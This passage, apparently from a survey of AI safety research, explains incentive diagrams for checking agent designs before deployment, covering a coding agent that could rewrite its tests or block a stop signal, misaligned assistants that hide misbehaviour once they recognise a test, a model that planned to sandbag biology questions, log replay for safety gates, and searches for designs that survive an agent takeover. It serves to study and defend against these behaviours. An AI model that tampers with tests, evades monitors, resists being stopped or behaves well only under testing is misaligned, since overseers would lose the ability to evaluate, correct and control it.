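Reward tampering would follow a different path, D₁ → K → U. Making the rule impossible to edit would block tampering but leave the agent just as much reason to find out what the rule is. Developers could remove that reason by telling agents the rule in advance, but this would also make any flaws in the rule easier to exploit.

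The diagram can't show exactly what such an agent is looking for, because the path from the agent's early actions to its score would look the same if K stood for the answers instead of the scoring rule.

The diagram also cannot show whether the agent cares about its score. On Turner's account, earlier training on automatically graded tasks could have strengthened a habit of investigating the grader, which would then appear even when it served no purpose. The behavioural test of intention could help tell these explanations apart. In a sealed simulation, researchers could give some agents the complete scoring rule at the start. Agents that wanted the rule to raise their scores would then have no reason to look for it, while agents acting out of habit might still do so.

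## Using the models in safety checks before deployment

Everitt and colleagues began their 2023 series by asking what makes an AI system safe enough to deploy and what evidence would be sufficient. Incentive analysis can supply some of that evidence before anyone trains the system, because it needs only a diagram of the design. Developers can then test whether the trained system acts on the incentives they found.

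### Eight designs for a coding agent

The following safety check is an invented example. A company wants an agent that fixes bugs. The agent edits files and runs commands (D), an automated test suite runs the resulting code, and the agent's score (U) is the share of tests that pass.

Two other variables worry the company. An agent that rewrites the test files (T) can pass without fixing anything. A supervisor can also end a run with a stop signal (S), and because a stopped agent earns nothing for unfinished work, an arrow runs from S to U in every design. The company has three choices to make:

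- Can the agent's actions alter the tests (D → T)?
- Does the score use the live tests (T → U), or a protected copy?
- Can the agent's actions affect the stop signal (D → S), for instance by ending the program that receives it?

Three yes-or-no choices give eight designs. The path criterion flags a variable if a path runs from the agent's decision, through that variable, to the agent's score.

| Design | Agent can alter tests | Score uses | Agent can affect stop signal | Flagged |
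|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Protected copy | No | Nothing |
| 2 | No | Live tests | No | Nothing |
| 3 | Yes | Protected copy | No | Nothing |
| 4 | Yes | Live tests | No | Tests |
| 5 | No | Protected copy | Yes | Stop signal |
| 6 | No | Live tests | Yes | Stop signal |
| 7 | Yes | Protected copy | Yes | Stop signal |
| 8 | Yes | Live tests | Yes | Tests and stop signal |

The criterion flags two designs for the tests and four for the stop signal, for a total of five, because it flags design 8 for both. Of the three remaining designs, design 3 may be the most useful, since fixing a bug often involves writing a new test.

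#### What a flag proves

A flag means only that at least one model on the graph has the incentive, as Everitt and colleagues proved. The company's real agent may be very different from that model.

For example, suppose that honest work passes 70% of the tests and that rewriting the tests passes all of them. In design 4, the agent gains 0.3 by rewriting them. If the scoring program detects rewritten tests 40% of the time and gives them a score of zero, rewriting earns 0.6 on average, which is less than the 0.7 from honest work.

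The graph is the same in both cases. In the second, the incentive formally remains, but it is now an incentive to leave the tests alone. The company needs numbers or experiments to find out which case it is in.

#### What an unflagged design still risks

In design 3, the agent can't raise its score by altering the tests, but it can still damage them. For example, it might delete a slow test to finish its work faster. The protected copy keeps the score accurate, but the company's engineers are left with a test suite that no longer catches a certain kind of bug. This harms the engineers even though, on Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent that maximises its score can't have intended it.

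All eight designs also have a path from the agent's actions through the code to the score, and the company can't remove it. The agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This code would pass every test, live or protected, without fixing the bug. Comparing the designs doesn't reveal this problem because it affects them all equally.

Finally, the check assumes that the agent pursues its score. An agent that picked up a habit of editing tests in earlier training might keep editing them in design 3, even though this would no longer raise its score.

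#### How a missing arrow defeats the check

Suppose the protected copy is on the same machine as the live tests, and any agent with permission to alter one can alter the other. The true graphs of designs 3 and 7 then have a path from the agent's actions through the copy to the score. The criterion should flag four designs for tampering with tests and six designs in all, leaving only designs 1 and 2. A company that had left out the arrow from the agent's actions to the copy would have approved design 3 because its graph was wrong, even though it applied the criterion correctly.

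A safeguard can add an arrow too. If the company installs a monitor that stops the run whenever a test file changes, design 3 gains the path D → T → S → U, and the criterion flags both the tests and the stop signal. The agent now has a reason to avoid setting off the monitor, which it could do by leaving the tests alone or by changing them in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

The three choices are therefore claims about the world that somebody has to check. An agent that can leave its assigned environment may be able to affect variables that aren't in the diagram.

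### What behavioural tests can add

The company can use experiments to look for arrows missing from the diagram. For example, it could instruct an agent to alter the protected copy in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do no damage. If the agent succeeds even once, that proves the arrow exists. A failure is weaker evidence that there is no arrow, because a later agent may find a way that this one missed.

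Experiments can also show whether an agent acts on an incentive. The company could train the agent in designs 3 and 4, which differ only in whether the score uses the live tests, and count how often the agent edits tests in each. If it edits them much more often in design 4, the effect on its score is probably the reason. If the rates are similar, the company should look for another explanation, such as a habit.

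The number of runs limits what such a test can show. If an agent edited tests in 1% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no edits in 300 runs. Seeing none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but a rate just below 1% could still mean nearly 100 edits over 10,000 uses. The estimate also applies only to situations like those in the sandbox.

### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

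How far behaviour in one environment can reveal an agent's choices in another is the question that Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, set out to answer. They make three main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world.
- The agent is **grounded**, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed it.
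- The agent picks whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to its model.

The observer sees the agent's decisions, their effects and the resulting utility, but not the model. Many models can fit the same observations and still give different predictions for a new environment. The observer can therefore rule out a decision only if some alternative is better in every model that fits. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

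In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can observe, and two of these types have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 works for both of those types, and treatment 0 works for one of them. Among all patients, treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prefers treatment 1. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1.

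The observer knows how the treatments work for the 40% of patients who already have that blood pressure. Treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. The AI might believe that only treatment 0 would work for them, or that only treatment 1 would. So the overall advantage it sees in treatment 1 could be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

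In general, if the utility is 0 or 1 and the agent sees nothing else about the case before deciding, the advantage of decision d over decision d* after an intervention do(Z = z) is at least

P(U = 1, Z = z | do(d)) + P(U = 0, Z = z | do(d*)) − 1

This gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 for treatment 1. The bound is tight, so no other analysis of the same observations could improve it. The bound is more useful when the new setting was already common during observation. If 90% of patients had blood pressure at level 1 and treatment 1 had an advantage of 0.2 among them, the other 10% couldn't reverse that advantage, and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

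Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. An observer could rule out a treatment only if one of the numbers in the following table were positive.

| What the observer can assume | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's probabilities are slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
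| The AI pursues a proxy, which is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI pursues a proxy with no known relation to health | −1 | −1 |

The last row corresponds to the objection that training may instil some goal other than the reward. If developers know nothing about how the agent's goal relates to the reward, they can't use its past behaviour to predict what it will do in a new environment. The same is true if the agent learns that some mechanism will change and the observer doesn't know how. However, observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range of possible behaviour.

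Bellot and colleagues prove that nobody can tell, even from a perfect record of an agent's behaviour, whether the agent regards its decisions as counterfactually fair, because the record always fits a model in which the decisions are fair.

A company that ran nearly all its sandbox tests with locked test files would have the same problem as the hospital. Its records would provide little evidence of what the agent would do if it could edit those files.

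### Causal models learned by capable agents

Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent that copes with enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The proof also shows how an observer who sees the agent's choices under enough of these changes can recover the model.

A simple bet shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether a biased coin will end up heads or tails. An experimenter announces that, with probability p, they will turn the coin to heads after it lands. The agent bets on tails when p is small and switches to heads when p reaches 0.2. At that point heads and tails must be equally likely, so if h is the coin's probability of landing heads, 0.2 + 0.8h = 0.5 and h = 0.375. The experimenter can work this out from the agent's choices alone.

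The proof uses similar questions about every variable that affects the utility. It applies to almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, as long as changes to the environment can alter the best policy. An observer who knows the optimal policy for every mixture of interventions can reconstruct the graph and all its probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly wrong and may miss weak arrows.

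In principle, then, developers could get a diagram from a capable agent instead of drawing it themselves. Richens and Everitt tried this with simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables. Doing the same for the coding agent would be much harder. The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as labelling an image, whereas a coding agent's commands change files. Richens and Everitt expected their proof to extend to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, does extend it. But a company with a handful of sandboxes would still be closer to the situation Bellot and colleagues describe, where many models would fit its records.

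### Agents that recognise a test

These methods rely on the agent behaving in tests as it would in use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that this will stop being a safe assumption as systems become more capable. They propose using game theory to check safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. They thought test-based safety cases might soon become relevant to regulation.

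A system can defeat a test without reasoning. In one experiment, researchers evolving digital organisms measured how quickly they replicated at particular times and tried to eliminate the fast ones. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly only at those times. In a case that did involve reasoning, a language model learned that high scores on biology questions would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then guessed that this was a test of its ethics and gave the correct ones.

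Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and deploys it only if it never produces insecure code. If deployed, the assistant will be used 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, in which case its goal would be to put vulnerabilities into the code it writes for real users.

A clean test record is no evidence of alignment if the assistant can always tell a test from real use, because a misaligned assistant can then behave well in every test and misbehave afterwards. A naive safety case assumes instead that a misaligned assistant misbehaves at a fixed rate, such as 1%. Under that assumption, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so after a clean record the odds that it is misaligned would fall below 1 in 20,000.

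If the assistant can never tell the difference, it has to choose one rate of misbehaviour, p, for both. Suppose that it values each vulnerability at 1, and values both secure code and not being deployed at 0. It will then maximise

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The assistant's best rate of misbehavior is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it introduces 10 vulnerabilities on average. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would misbehave less often, so its chance of passing would still be about 37%, but the average would fall to one vulnerability. In this model, more tests reduce the damage but don't make the company more likely to catch the assistant.

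The result is sensitive to the assistant's preferences. If it valued each secure answer in deployment even a thousandth as much as a vulnerability, its best policy would be never to misbehave, because 10,000 secure answers would be worth as much as 10 vulnerabilities and carry no risk of failing the tests.

#### Occasional clues

In practice, an assistant may only sometimes be able to tell whether it is in a test or in real use. Kovařík and colleagues consider one that usually sees nothing informative but sometimes finds conclusive evidence either way.

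Suppose that 5% of real uses contain such evidence and tests never do. A misaligned assistant that behaves well unless it sees the evidence can pass any number of tests and then introduce 500 vulnerabilities in real use. With the payoffs above, this strategy is best for the assistant whenever more than about one real use in a thousand contains such evidence. Extra tests are then useless, and the company would do better to look for whatever distinguishes real uses from tests.

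If tests often contain clues that they are tests but real uses don't, an input without such clues is probably a real use. The assistant may then misbehave whenever it sees no clues, so a sufficiently realistic test can catch it.

A causal influence diagram can represent this problem with a node for whether the system is in a test, an arrow from that node to a clue, and an information link from the clue to the decision. If misbehaviour has different consequences in tests and in real use, the graph admits a response incentive on being in a test. Removing every such clue would remove the incentive, so the company could add clue removal as a fourth yes-or-no choice, giving sixteen designs. But the diagram is especially likely to be missing an arrow here, because almost any detail of a test could be a clue.

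Testing also can't catch harm that the tester doesn't recognise. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, in which the assistant pursues its goals with no risk of detection. A misaligned assistant would then never choose to behave well, however many tests it faced. They describe their models as basic illustrations, and warn against concluding that enough tests can make the harm as small as a company likes.

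### Replaying logs before a change

Developers keep changing an agent after they deploy it, and each change raises the question of whether it is still safe. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study how much a company can learn about this from logs it already has. In their main case, a second model scores the risk of each command the agent proposes. The current system runs every command, and the company wants to add a gate that blocks the risky ones.

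The method replays each logged run until the new gate would have done something different. For example, a run has four commands with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the gate blocks any score above 0.94. The first two commands would have gone ahead as before. What happens at the third depends on the kind of gate:

- **A stopping gate** ends the run. The company has to decide in advance how to count a stopped run, for instance as a failed task with no further harm. The log must also show when any harm occurred, because the gate would have prevented harm from the fourth command but not from the second.
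- **A retry gate** refuses the command and lets the agent try something else. No log shows what the agent would have tried. The company can only put limits on the harm, or restore the saved state of the machine at that point and run the agent from there.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with agents that typed commands in a sandbox. They logged 7,200 runs and evaluated two retry gates. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could be 95% confident that harm would occur in at most 25% of runs, and similarly confident that the agent would complete at least 37% of its tasks.

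| | Share of runs with harm, from the log alone | With reruns from saved states | In live runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.279 | 0.288 | Reject |
| Gate 2 | 0.100 to 0.451 | 0.158 | 0.165 | Approve |

The log alone wasn't enough to make either decision, but the reruns led to the same decisions as live testing. They took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. A simpler method, treating every refusal as the end of the run, would have given an estimate of 0.2445 for gate 1's harm and led to the gate being wrongly approved.

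Replay can predict a new gate's effect only if nothing else changes and the agent doesn't anticipate the gate. In causal games, adding a gate the agent doesn't anticipate is a post-policy intervention. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the agent's prompt, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 runs, significantly more often than replay had predicted. The prediction could also fail if the agent learned about the gate from experience.

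Replay didn't help with a new model, which reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the company would have had to start again. The experiments also used only honest agents from one family of models. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work any limits on the risk from agents that recognise oversight.

### Searching for safer systems

A company can compare eight designs by hand, but a system of several agents can have far more. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, automate the search. They describe a design by its agents, the tools each agent can use, and which agents can communicate. The search is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. A language model proposes a design, and another looks for the most harmful way to take over one of its agents. The designer aims to maximise

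quality when nothing is wrong + η × safety under the worst takeover

where η sets the importance of safety. After each round, the designer sees the five worst results out of 25 attempts and revises one of its earlier designs. It usually picks one that scored well, but sometimes tries a weaker one so that it doesn't settle too early.

Nöther and colleagues tested this in six environments. The table gives the results for four of them, with safety on a scale from 1 to 5. The initial designs already had common safeguards, such as giving each agent only the tools it needed.

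| Task | Initial design, no takeover | Initial design, one agent taken over | MaMa's design, one agent taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

Quality stayed about the same or improved. The best designs often required three agents for any action, with one to request it, another to prepare it and a third to approve it. They also had agents watch one another and try to repair any damage. However, preparing for more takeovers could lower quality. When the search assumed three agents might be hostile instead of one, the personal assistant's quality score fell from 3.4 to 1.5.

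Language models assign these scores, and their ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 50 runs. The scores don't prove that a design is safe, because the search may miss the worst takeover. Testing also requires a lot of computing power, since every design has to run both with and without an adversary.

MaMa assumes that some agent will do harm and limits the damage, whereas the path criterion checks whether an agent has a reason to do harm. MaMa's designs can therefore protect against an agent with an unknown goal or a bad habit, which a diagram based on the score would miss. But most of the designs remained effective only while the adversary controlled three agents or fewer. In the main experiments, every agent in a system ran on the same language model, so a flaw in that model could affect all of them at once, including the one that approves the others' actions.
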